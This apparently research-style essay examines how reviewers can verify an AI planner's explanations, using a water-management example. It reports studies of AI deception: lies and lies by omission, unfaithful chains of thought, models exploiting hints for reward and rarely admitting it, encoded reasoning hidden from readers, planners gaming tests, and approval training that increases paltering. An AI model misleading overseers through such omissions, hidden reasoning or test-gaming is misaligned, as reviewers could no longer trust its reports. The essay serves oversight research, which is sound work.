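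An explanation that suits every possible listener may repeat what the actual listener already knows. The robot can avoid this by asking questions first. For example, it can ask whether the commander knows that a certain passage has collapsed, and explain nothing more if the answer makes the plan look optimal. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that this might amount to "lying by omission", since the robot exploits what the person doesn't know to say less. The robot may also be wrong about the person in ways it has not considered. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, suggest that it should infer this when an explanation fails to satisfy the person, and then seek more information. This would not help when a reviewer has just approved Plan B, because the planner would see no dissatisfaction.

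A harder problem is that the two models may use different terms. The program finds differences between models by comparing two lists of statements, which works only if both lists use the same terms. Sreedharan and colleagues have extended the method to people whose model is the planner's with some facts left out. But a planner that has studied every soil survey and drilling record might have formed a concept that overlaps several of the terms hydrologists use but matches none of them. The reviewers couldn't add a link from that concept to recharge, because their simulator has no variable for the concept. And if the planner is a neural network, it may not have a list of statements to compare.

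Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that people can work out the optimal plan in any model as well as the planner can. They suspect that participants so often failed to question plans that were suboptimal on their maps because this assumption did not hold. Reviewers with a simulator can check whether Plan A works once they add recharge. To check that it beats every alternative, they or a program they trust must be able to search the alternatives.

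### Explanations that contain falsehoods

In the original method, every correction has to agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this restriction, a planner could give false explanations that contradict its own model, and these may be shorter than true ones. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescue worker whose winding route puzzles a teammate with an old map. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and the worker would have to mention all of them to justify the detour truthfully. The worker could instead satisfy the teammate by falsely claiming that one particular door is blocked.

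The same could happen with Plan A. Suppose three cheaper plans appear to work in the simulator, but each would fail in reality for a different reason. A truthful planner would need four corrections, one for recharge and one for each rival plan. A planner free to lie could replace the last three with a single false claim that flooding costs nothing, so a preference for short explanations would favor the lie.

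Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people about such lies. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, participants were generally positive about lying for the greater good, especially if the teammate would not find out, but were reluctant if the lie would come to light. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating. Reviewers can't allow a planner to tell even well-meant lies, because they would add the false statement to their simulator and use it to judge the next plan.

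A true but minimal explanation may also mislead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, since they may rely on the listener's false beliefs to stay simple. The empty explanation of Plan B is an extreme case, because it relies on the reviewers' false belief that people who use less metered water use less water overall.

With a classical planner, a program can enforce honesty by checking each correction against the planner's explicit model. Reviewers of a neural-network planner have no such model, so they need separate evidence that the planner used the mechanism it stated.

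### Explanations from language models

Some later methods learn which explanations people accept instead of using an explicit model of the listener. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, warn that the resulting explanations may no longer be true, only "whatever users find to be satisfying". The same warning applies to a language model trained to explain itself using people's ratings.

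A language model can also estimate what the listener believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects the assumption that an assistive robot knows its user's model, since users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. A language model reads the user's question and the robot's own records, such as its database of objects, and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from those records. It can point out differences that don't affect whether the plan is optimal, such as a mistaken belief about the starting conditions. This is closer to what reviewers need for Plan B, but the robot has explicit records for the language model to read, whereas a planner whose world model is implicit in its weights would have to report on itself.

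Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose making the model an active teacher, whose success depends on how much the user learns. *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes a multi-turn conversation in which a language model learns what the user understands and uses this to help the user understand the model better. A planner working this way might ask the reviewers where they think the winter runoff goes. If they said it all leaves the region, the planner could begin its account of recharge from that belief. It could also teach the reviewers a concept they have no word for, which model reconciliation can't do because it needs a shared vocabulary from the start.

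Kim and colleagues accept that such a conversation may give up completeness for interaction, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the procedure. For reviewers, the conversation may be most useful for understanding a mechanism after the planner has disclosed it. It is less useful for checking whether the planner has disclosed everything, since a planner with an accurate model of the reviewers' beliefs can also predict which omissions they are unlikely to notice.

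### The cost in good plans

A strict disclosure rule will sometimes reject plans that would have worked. Nobody appears to have measured how often. The closest work concerns planners that choose between a better plan and one that is easier to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues have the planner pick the plan that minimises

|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *P*) − *C*min(*P*)),

where |*E*| is the number of corrections in the explanation and α sets the weight on the extra cost of a suboptimal plan. In their demonstration, a low α led a robot to clear a blocked passage, which was expensive but required only one correction. With a higher α, it took its cheapest route and gave three.

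In the earlier version where Plan A costs 10 million dollars but saves farmers 4 million in fertiliser, its net cost is 6 million, while lining the canals would cost 8 million. To show that Plan A is cheaper, the planner has to explain both recharge and silt, so |*E*| is 2. Lining the canals needs no explanation but costs 2 million more. With costs in millions, Plan A scores 2 and the canals score 2α, so the planner proposes the canals whenever α is below 1. A rule that punishes poor explanations encourages planners to behave as though α were low. The region may then pay an extra 2 million dollars without anyone rejecting Plan A, because the planner never proposes it.

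Whether to reject an unexplained plan outright depends on what the reviewers stand to lose. Suppose the plan would bring $10 million of benefit if it worked and do $40 million of damage if it didn't. Approving it makes sense only if its chance of working is above 80 percent, and without an account of the mechanism the reviewers have little basis for being that confident. If they could first run a trial that put only $1 million at risk, a chance above 1 in 11 would justify the trial. Outright rejection therefore suits plans whose harm would be large and hard to reverse. A trial suits the rest, provided that it would reveal the harm, which a trial of Plan B would not do if it measured only metered use.

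## Whether the stated mechanism is the one the planner used

A planner that runs on a language model can write a convincing account of recharge whether or not recharge influenced its choice of Plan A. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output. Researchers have tested faithfulness mainly on quiz questions and short decisions. They either add something to the input that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, or check whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a slightly different case.

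### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the first test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features swayed language models' answers without appearing in their *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic applied the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) repeated it in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models, both recent and older, from nine families.

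In the experiment, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the model's answer, and then asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

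Anthropic tested the models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. This should worry reviewers whose planner was trained to score well in a simulator, because that training also rewards the outcome and not the planner's explanation of it.

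Young's rates are higher, averaging 69.7 percent over 10,276 switched answers, but they vary widely between models. They also depend on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, main judge | Acknowledged the hint, second method |
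|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39 percent in one study and 74.8 percent in the other. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, that its judge accepted looser acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Reviewers would therefore learn little from a planner's faithfulness rate unless they knew how the tester had worded the hints and judged the replies. They also couldn't infer the rate from a model's size, because Young found almost no relation between the two.

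Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those in which the model was told it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A planner that proposed winter flooding last year might propose it again partly for consistency, but give recharge as its only reason.

Reviewers also need to know which text to read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in 10,506 switched answers. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8 percent, it mentioned the hint in neither. A disclosure resembles the answer more than the reasoning, so reviewers who receive only the disclosure may miss a factor that the planner mentioned in its reasoning.

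*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model used. Suppose a drilling company's report convinced the planner that recharge would work. If the planner explains recharge correctly but doesn't cite the report, the reviewers still have the link their simulator lacks. They would also want the report, to judge how far to trust that link, but leaving it out doesn't make the stated mechanism false.

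### When the text carries the computation

A chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. If a model can answer a question without writing anything, its written reasoning may play no part in reaching the answer, but it has to store intermediate results in the text when a task takes more steps than it can manage internally.

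Plan A probably involves both kinds of task. The planner could recall that flooded fields recharge aquifers and choose the plan without writing anything. Working out how much water remains in the wells each week from December to July is more likely to need the text. Reviewers can test whether the planner used its written calculation by changing the recharge from 20 units to 5 and letting it continue from there. If its predicted supply falls from 100 to 85, it used the number. If the prediction stays at 100, it did not rely on the written calculation. Neither result explains why the planner believed that flooding the fields would recharge the aquifer.

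Text that carries the computation can also be hard to read. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning steps in text whose meaning a human reader would not see. Reviewers cannot assume that newer models will be easier to follow, because OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Predicting what the model will do

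Newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer answers changed by a hint to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore used a test that needs no hint. A model decides, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the predictor should be right more often when it has the explanation.

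Write *A*₀ for the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ for its accuracy with them. The measure is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, explanations have removed 10 of the 30 points of error, and the score is one third. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with scores between 11 and 37 percent.

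This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain real information, but much of the benefit may come from the explanations simply being sensible. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. A competent hydrologist's guess at why the planner chose Plan A might be nearly as useful as the planner's own account.

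Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle was clear and covered both cases, and only the second case showed that the model didn't follow it.

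Hong and Roth gave this kind of test to people as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. But in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of explanations varied greatly by topic, averaging 42.8 percent for diagnosing diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas. They also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, though a planner seeking approval may have one.

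### Training models to describe themselves

Training can make a model much better at identifying what influenced its answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, quiz questions with hints and asked whether and how its answer would change without the hint. They could check each reply by removing the hint. The model was exactly right 8.9 percent of the time before training and 83.4 percent after training on examples of its own behaviour. A different model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B reached only 58.1 percent, which suggests that Qwen3-8B had some information about itself that the other model lacked.

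Later work casts doubt on that advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours, most from real user conversations, and found that a model trained to predict another did as well as one trained to predict itself. If this holds for planners, reviewers could get equally good predictions from a separate model that is trained on the planner's past behaviour and has no stake in the plan.

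Developers keep updating their models, so a planner might learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while penalising changes in the behaviour itself, though some changes still occurred. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its current behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 percent of cases on three tasks, although every training example described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old version better. A model's explanations can therefore follow changes in its behaviour, but reviewers should retest them after each update.

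A plan's causal mechanism includes how strongly each factor affects the plan, and models can learn to report such strengths. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character gave five features random weights, which never appeared in the training data. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how heavily it was weighing each feature, its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74. It also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices where the researchers had not implanted preferences. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained, though Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people is around 0.80.

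Gains from this kind of training can be narrow. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. Detection of planted hints improved by 35 points, but prediction on more general variations of a question improved by only 2. The improvement also did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. A planner trained this way might disclose more of its reasons for choosing Plan A but no more of its reasons for rejecting lining the canals.

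Most of these successes also involve questions of the form "If this factor were absent, would your answer change?" Reviewers can ask this only about factors they have already thought of, and the reviewers of Plan B have not thought of private wells. They need the planner to name a cause without being asked about it, which is harder to train. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on open-ended explanations and got mixed results. A large model improved from 59 to 68 percent at attributing its answer to a planted hint, but a small one did not improve. On behaviours outside the hint setting, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check a model's self-descriptions by more rigorous means.

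### From a quiz question to a plan

In the hint experiment, researchers know what changed the answer because they inserted the hint. Reviewers of a plan have no known cause to check the planner's account against. A plan also depends on several causal links, and Plan A has four between the flooded fields and the summer supply. If an account describes each link correctly nine times in ten, and errors in different links are independent, it would get all four right only about 66 percent of the time.

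Reviewers can bring the experiment closer to their own problem by planting a mechanism. They give one copy of the planner the region's usual records and another copy the same records plus an invented survey in which households drill private wells when prices rise. If only the second copy proposes Plan B, its account should mention the wells. Reviewers can repeat this with other invented mechanisms to estimate how often the planner discloses a mechanism that changed its plan. The estimate would apply to mechanisms the planner had just read about. The planner might disclose mechanisms it learned in training less often, or be less able to explain them.

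### The withdrawal test

Karvonen and colleagues checked an explanation by changing the supposed cause. They found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short computer function called with the numbers 10 and 2. The function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model usually answered 2 to 9. One explanation was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", suggest the ends of a range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

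Reviewers can test a stated mechanism the same way. They usually can't run the deletion test directly on a neural network, but they can tell the planner that a link in the mechanism does not exist and see whether it withdraws the plan.

For Plan A, reviewers might write: "Assume that water from flooded fields cannot reach the aquifer. Natural recharge and the surface supply of 80 units are unchanged." The second sentence limits the change to the mechanism being tested. If they only mentioned a layer of clay under the region, the planner might infer that rain can't reach the aquifer either, and drop the plan for that reason. They should use a fresh session, so that an earlier answer doesn't influence the new one, and repeat the request many times with and without the assumption. Karvonen and colleagues accepted a claimed cause only if changing it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least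 50 percentage points.

| Planner's response when told recharge is impossible | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Withdraws Plan A and predicts a shortage of 20 | The plan relies on recharge, as stated |
| Keeps Plan A and buys 20 units from a neighbouring region | The plan has a backup |
| Keeps Plan A and still predicts 100 units, with no new source | Its prediction relies on something else, or it ignored the assumption |
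| Withdraws Plan A, and also does so when told that an irrelevant link is impossible | It gives way to any objection |

The last row needs a control. Reviewers might tell the planner that flooding leaves no silt, in a version of the problem where silt doesn't affect which plan is best. A planner reasoning from recharge should keep Plan A. Reviewers can also weaken the link instead of removing it. If only half as much recharge reaches the wells, the planner should predict a supply of 90 or propose flooding 80 units rather than 40.

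The test can expose a false account of Plan B. Suppose the planner says the whole 20-unit fall in metered use will come from households repairing leaks, when in its world model repairs account for 5 units and private wells for 15. The reviewers tell it to assume that nobody repairs any leaks. If its account were true, it would predict metered use of 100. If it predicts 85 instead, 15 units of the fall must come from a mechanism it hasn't disclosed, and the reviewers learn this without having to think of private wells themselves.

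Reviewers should run the test rather than rely on the planner's prediction of the result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the hint changed about half of the answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. A planner that predicts its own behavior more accurately could still save reviewers effort by suggesting which links to test first.

Failing the withdrawal test is stronger evidence than passing it. A planner that relies on the correlation with wet winters may still withdraw Plan A when told that recharge is impossible, because its textbook account no longer works. A test that changes recharge without naming it is harder to pass without relying on the stated mechanism. One such change is the neighbouring town's spring pumping, which takes 10 of the added units. The stated mechanism then implies a supply of 90, but a planner that relies on the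 correlation might still predict 100.

Neither version reveals a side effect, such as nitrate in drinking wells, that the account omits and that doesn't affect the numbers the reviewers check. A planner that recognises the test could also give whatever answers make its account look honest.

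## How a planner can mislead by leaving mechanisms out

A planner can mislead reviewers by leaving out a mechanism, even if everything it says is true. This is *selective disclosure*. For example, a planner could say that under Plan B, raising the price will cut metered use by 20 units, households will repair leaking pipes, and metered use will then match the surface supply. Reviewers who check each claim will find nothing wrong, but the account omits the private wells.

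Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar situation as a game between a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. In a plan review, the planner is in the seller's position because it gains from approval, and the reviewers can check what it tells them but not what it omits. The first result was surprisingly favorable to buyers.

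### Why silence should give a bad plan away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller writes "at least six" on a box, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. The seller foresees this and labels every box with the true number.

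Economists call this result *unravelling*. To apply it to plans, suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the planner knows it, and the planner's reward equals the reviewers' estimate of that quality.

1. If every planner kept silent, the reviewers would estimate each plan at the average, 0.5.
2. A planner with a plan better than 0.5 would then gain by disclosing its quality.
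3. Once those planners disclose, the silent plans lie between 0 and 0.5, so the reviewers lower their estimate of a silent plan to 0.25.
4. Planners with plans between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the estimate to 0.125. This continues until only a plan of quality 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman can report or conceal any of many pieces of data. The salesman never has to accept less than his product is worth to an informed buyer, because he can always reveal everything. Buyers who reason correctly also value products correctly on average, so if no product is undervalued, none can be overvalued, and concealment gains the salesman nothing.

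If this result held for plan reviews, the reviewers wouldn't need to know about private wells. They could ask for total water use under Plan B and treat a refusal to answer as a sign that use would be as high as it could be. The planner would then do best to report 95.

### The conditions, and the one that fails

| Condition for unravelling | Box of apples | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| The seller cannot lie | The buyer can count the apples | Reviewers can check some statements now, but most forecasts only later |
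| Disclosing and checking cost nothing | A label is cheap | A long account takes up the reviewers' time |
| The buyer knows what could be missing | The box holds between 0 and 100 | The reviewers of Plan B have never thought of private wells |
| The buyer knows that the seller is informed | The seller has counted | The planner may never have modelled the link |

Even a small cost of disclosure leaves some bad plans hidden. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the equation for the quality below which a seller discloses nothing. With quality between 0 and 1 as before, and a disclosure cost of 0.1, every plan worth less than 0.2 stays hidden.

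Reviewers who have never thought of private wells are in a worse position, because they don't notice that the planner has left them out. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that a product might have a harmful effect. The more such customers there are, the less likely the monopolist is to disclose it. Assuming the worst about everything the planner hasn't mentioned wouldn't protect the reviewers, because an unmentioned mechanism might take 15 units from the aquifer, or 50, or poison it. Milgrom notes that his game has no equilibrium of this kind if the buyer has no least favourable case to assume. Reviewers who tried to assume one anyway would reject every plan.

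The last condition fails even when reviewers know what to ask. Suppose a reviewer asks about private wells, and the planner replies that it has no forecast for them. It may be withholding the forecast, or it may never have modelled the wells. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it.

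*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings if released. One answer, as Smith explains, is that some managers have no information and can't prove they have none, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or has bad news.

### Hiding among the uninformed

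In this example, plan quality again ranges from 0 to 1, but the planner has only an even chance of knowing its plan's quality. An informed planner discloses the quality if it is above some threshold *t* and otherwise keeps quiet, while an uninformed planner has nothing to disclose.

Out of 200 planners, 100 are uninformed, and their plans average 0.5. Of the 100 informed planners, 100*t* have plans below the threshold, which average *t*/2. The average quality of a silent plan is therefore

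(100 × 0.5 + 100*t* × *t*/2) / (100 + 100*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)).

A planner exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing, which earns it *t*, or by keeping quiet, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal gives

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0,

so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

In this example, informed planners hide the quality of every plan below about 0.41. These plans are worth 0.21 on average, but reviewers value them at twice that. Reviewers also give uninformed planners' plans an estimate of 0.41, which undervalues them because they average 0.5. The reviewers know the odds and reason perfectly, so their estimates are right on average, but they can't tell which of the plans whose quality is undisclosed are bad.

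More confidence that the planner is informed helps, but it lowers the threshold slowly. If *p* is the chance that the planner is uninformed, Smith's general equation gives a threshold of √*p* / (1 + √*p*) for plans like these.

| Chance that the planner is uninformed | Informed planners hide plans below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

Even if reviewers are 99 percent sure the planner is informed, the planner can hide the worst 9 percent of its plans. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive, so he can keep quiet about a low-quality product and let buyers suppose the test was inconclusive.

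Reviewers usually have to approve or reject a plan, not just estimate its quality. Suppose they approve any plan they expect to be worth at least 0.4, and informed planners keep quiet about plans below that threshold. The plans whose planners stay silent then average just over 0.41, so the reviewers approve all of them, including every bad plan that informed planners concealed. If the reviewers raise the threshold to 0.5, these plans average about 0.42 and the reviewers reject them all, including the uninformed planners' plans, half of which are good enough to approve.

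Being able to keep quiet can also affect which plans a planner develops. Suppose it can choose between a plan certain to be worth 0.5 and a riskier one equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9. The riskier plan is worth less on average, at 0.45. But if it turns out well, the planner discloses this and gets a reward of 0.9, and if it turns out badly, the planner keeps quiet and gets 0.41. Its average reward is about 0.66, so it prefers the riskier plan, at least until the reviewers learn to treat silence more harshly.

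A real planner may be informed about recharge but not about private wells, so the same doubt arises separately for each mechanism. Guaranteeing honesty alone would not help. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor that is allowed to withhold information but not to lie, and it could still mislead by leaving mechanisms out.

### Omission without intent

The game describes a planner that calculates what to hide, but training can produce the same omissions without any calculation. Suppose a planner mentions private wells in half of its accounts of Plan B. Reviewers approve 20 percent of the accounts that mention the wells and 90 percent of those that don't, so about 82 percent of the approved accounts omit them. If developers train the planner to imitate its approved accounts, and it does so accurately, it will omit the wells about 82 percent of the time. After a second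 round of approval and training, it will omit them about 95 percent of the time. The planner never needs a goal of deceiving anyone, and the reviewers may believe they are rewarding clear writing.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect of this kind in a simulated shop where the AI assistant could see information about the products' features but the shopper could see only the prices. The study compared two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded them for immediate user satisfaction. *Paltering*, the use of literally true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8 percent after training. It was also associated with a larger loss on the study's measure of how well shoppers' decisions served them, 0.89 after training compared with 0.49 before, which made it the most harmful of the four misleading habits the study tracked.

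The training changed what the models reported more than what they appeared to believe. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases before training and 67.9 percent after. Liang and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The false claims were lies rather than omissions, but if the same holds for planners, a planner trained on approval may still represent the wells after it has stopped mentioning them.

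The size of the effect depends on the setting. Paltering rose by only 7.9 percent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and by 4.1 percent on political questions. The study also used another language model to judge which replies were misleading. That model agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90 percent of cases, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

Other results suggest that training on people's preferences doesn't make every kind of dishonesty more common. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models and found no significant difference in how often those with and without preference training faked their answers. With only six models, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Faking an answer is also different from omitting a true but unwelcome fact.

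Candour can also change when the reward ignores it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure. Between runs, the share of puzzles it solved varied only from 34 to 49 percent, while the share of failures it admitted varied from 26 to 90 percent. Half the runs ended with more admissions than the starting model and half with fewer. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered nothing but tiny rounding errors, the admission rate still ranged from 19 to 85 percent. They found similar instability in larger models, though those models' success rates varied more too.

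Reviewers can therefore infer little about a planner's candour from its predecessor's record, even if developers trained both in the same way and both plan equally well. Feng and colleagues also found that when training gave the model no rule for using a polite phrase, how often it used the phrase varied from 0 to 90 percent between runs. When training tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, however, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A planner may therefore be more likely to retain a precise rule, such as "state total water use for every plan", than a general habit of being forthcoming.

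Some developers may want selective disclosure. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to protect the interests of the people they represent by choosing what to reveal, while remaining truthful. This is reasonable for an agent negotiating a price. The researchers excluded facts that a client must disclose, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application, and they acknowledge that testing whether agents disclose such facts is a separate task. A planner built on a model trained this way might treat the reviewers as the other side of a negotiation.

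### Letting reviewers choose the questions

When the planner has to forecast a list of outcomes that the reviewers chose, it can no longer leave one out without the reviewers noticing. Asked for total water use under Plan B, it has to report 95, give a false figure or say that it doesn't know. If it reports 80, later measurements can expose the lie. If it claims not to know, the reviewers at least learn that the plan has an unforecast effect on something they care about, and they can ask for a trial.

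The reviewers shouldn't let the planner decide which forecasts to present. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Reviewers with time to examine 5 forecasts out of 20 would do better to have the planner commit to all 20 before they pick 5 at random. They would then have a 25 percent chance of examining any given false forecast.

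This remedy still covers only the outcomes that reviewers think to list. If the list stays the same between reviews, it also shows planners, or the training process that shapes them, where harm will go unnoticed.

### Asking for everything

Reviewers could instead require the planner to disclose every causal link in its world model that the plan affects. The planner would then find it harder to omit the wells, but it could easily hide them among the other links. Suppose it lists 2,000 links and the reviewers have time to study 100. If they choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of reading about the wells. The chance may be smaller if the planner chooses the order.

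A complete account can also be too difficult to use. In Grossman's example, a doctor wants to explain to a patient his contribution to ulcer research. The information would help the patient choose between doctors, but understanding it might take four years of medical school. Similarly, the planner may base a forecast about soil chemistry on sound reasoning that no reviewer could follow in the time available.

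Reviewers can read less if the planner sorts its links by their effect on the listed outcomes, but then they depend on the planner's estimates of those effects. A minimal explanation is short but, as in Plan B, can leave out the wells entirely. A separate AI system could read all 2,000 links and flag the important ones, but it would need to recognise that the wells matter and have no incentive to get the plan approved.

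### Rival planners

A planner arguing for Plan A gains by revealing Plan B's private wells, and one arguing for Plan B gains by revealing Plan A's nitrate. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the principle that the parties will reveal the whole truth if, whatever it is, at least one of them wants the decision-maker to know it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which variables matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because being suspicious of a single party can be enough. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally doesn't bring out all the information unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The reviewers of Plan B don't know which variables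 matter, so they need rivals who really want different outcomes.

Rival planners also need to draw on different information. If each of three planners has an independent 50 percent chance of having modelled private wells, the chance that at least one has done so is 87.5 percent. If all three are copies of the same model, or learned from the same records, the chance may be no better than 50 percent. Reviewers could use models from different developers, but these may still share sources and therefore omit the same mechanisms.

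Giving planners opposed interests is also harder than it looks. Two planners may propose different price increases that both push households to use private wells. Each gains if its own plan is chosen, but neither gains from drawing attention to groundwater. Both also have a reason to stay quiet if they expect to appear before the same reviewers again and do better when reviewers ask fewer questions. A critic rewarded only for finding important omissions would avoid this problem, but would have a reason to exaggerate what it finds.

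### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a person judges. Each debater can challenge a step in the other's argument, then a step within that step, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If the planner claims that Plan B leaves the aquifer untouched, an opponent could point the reviewers to one street where households have ordered wells.

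Debate can fail when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), crediting Barnes (2020), describes the problem as a claim broken into parts, only one of which is false, when neither debater knows which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies it as the main way debate could fail to give the same result as a full examination of the argument.

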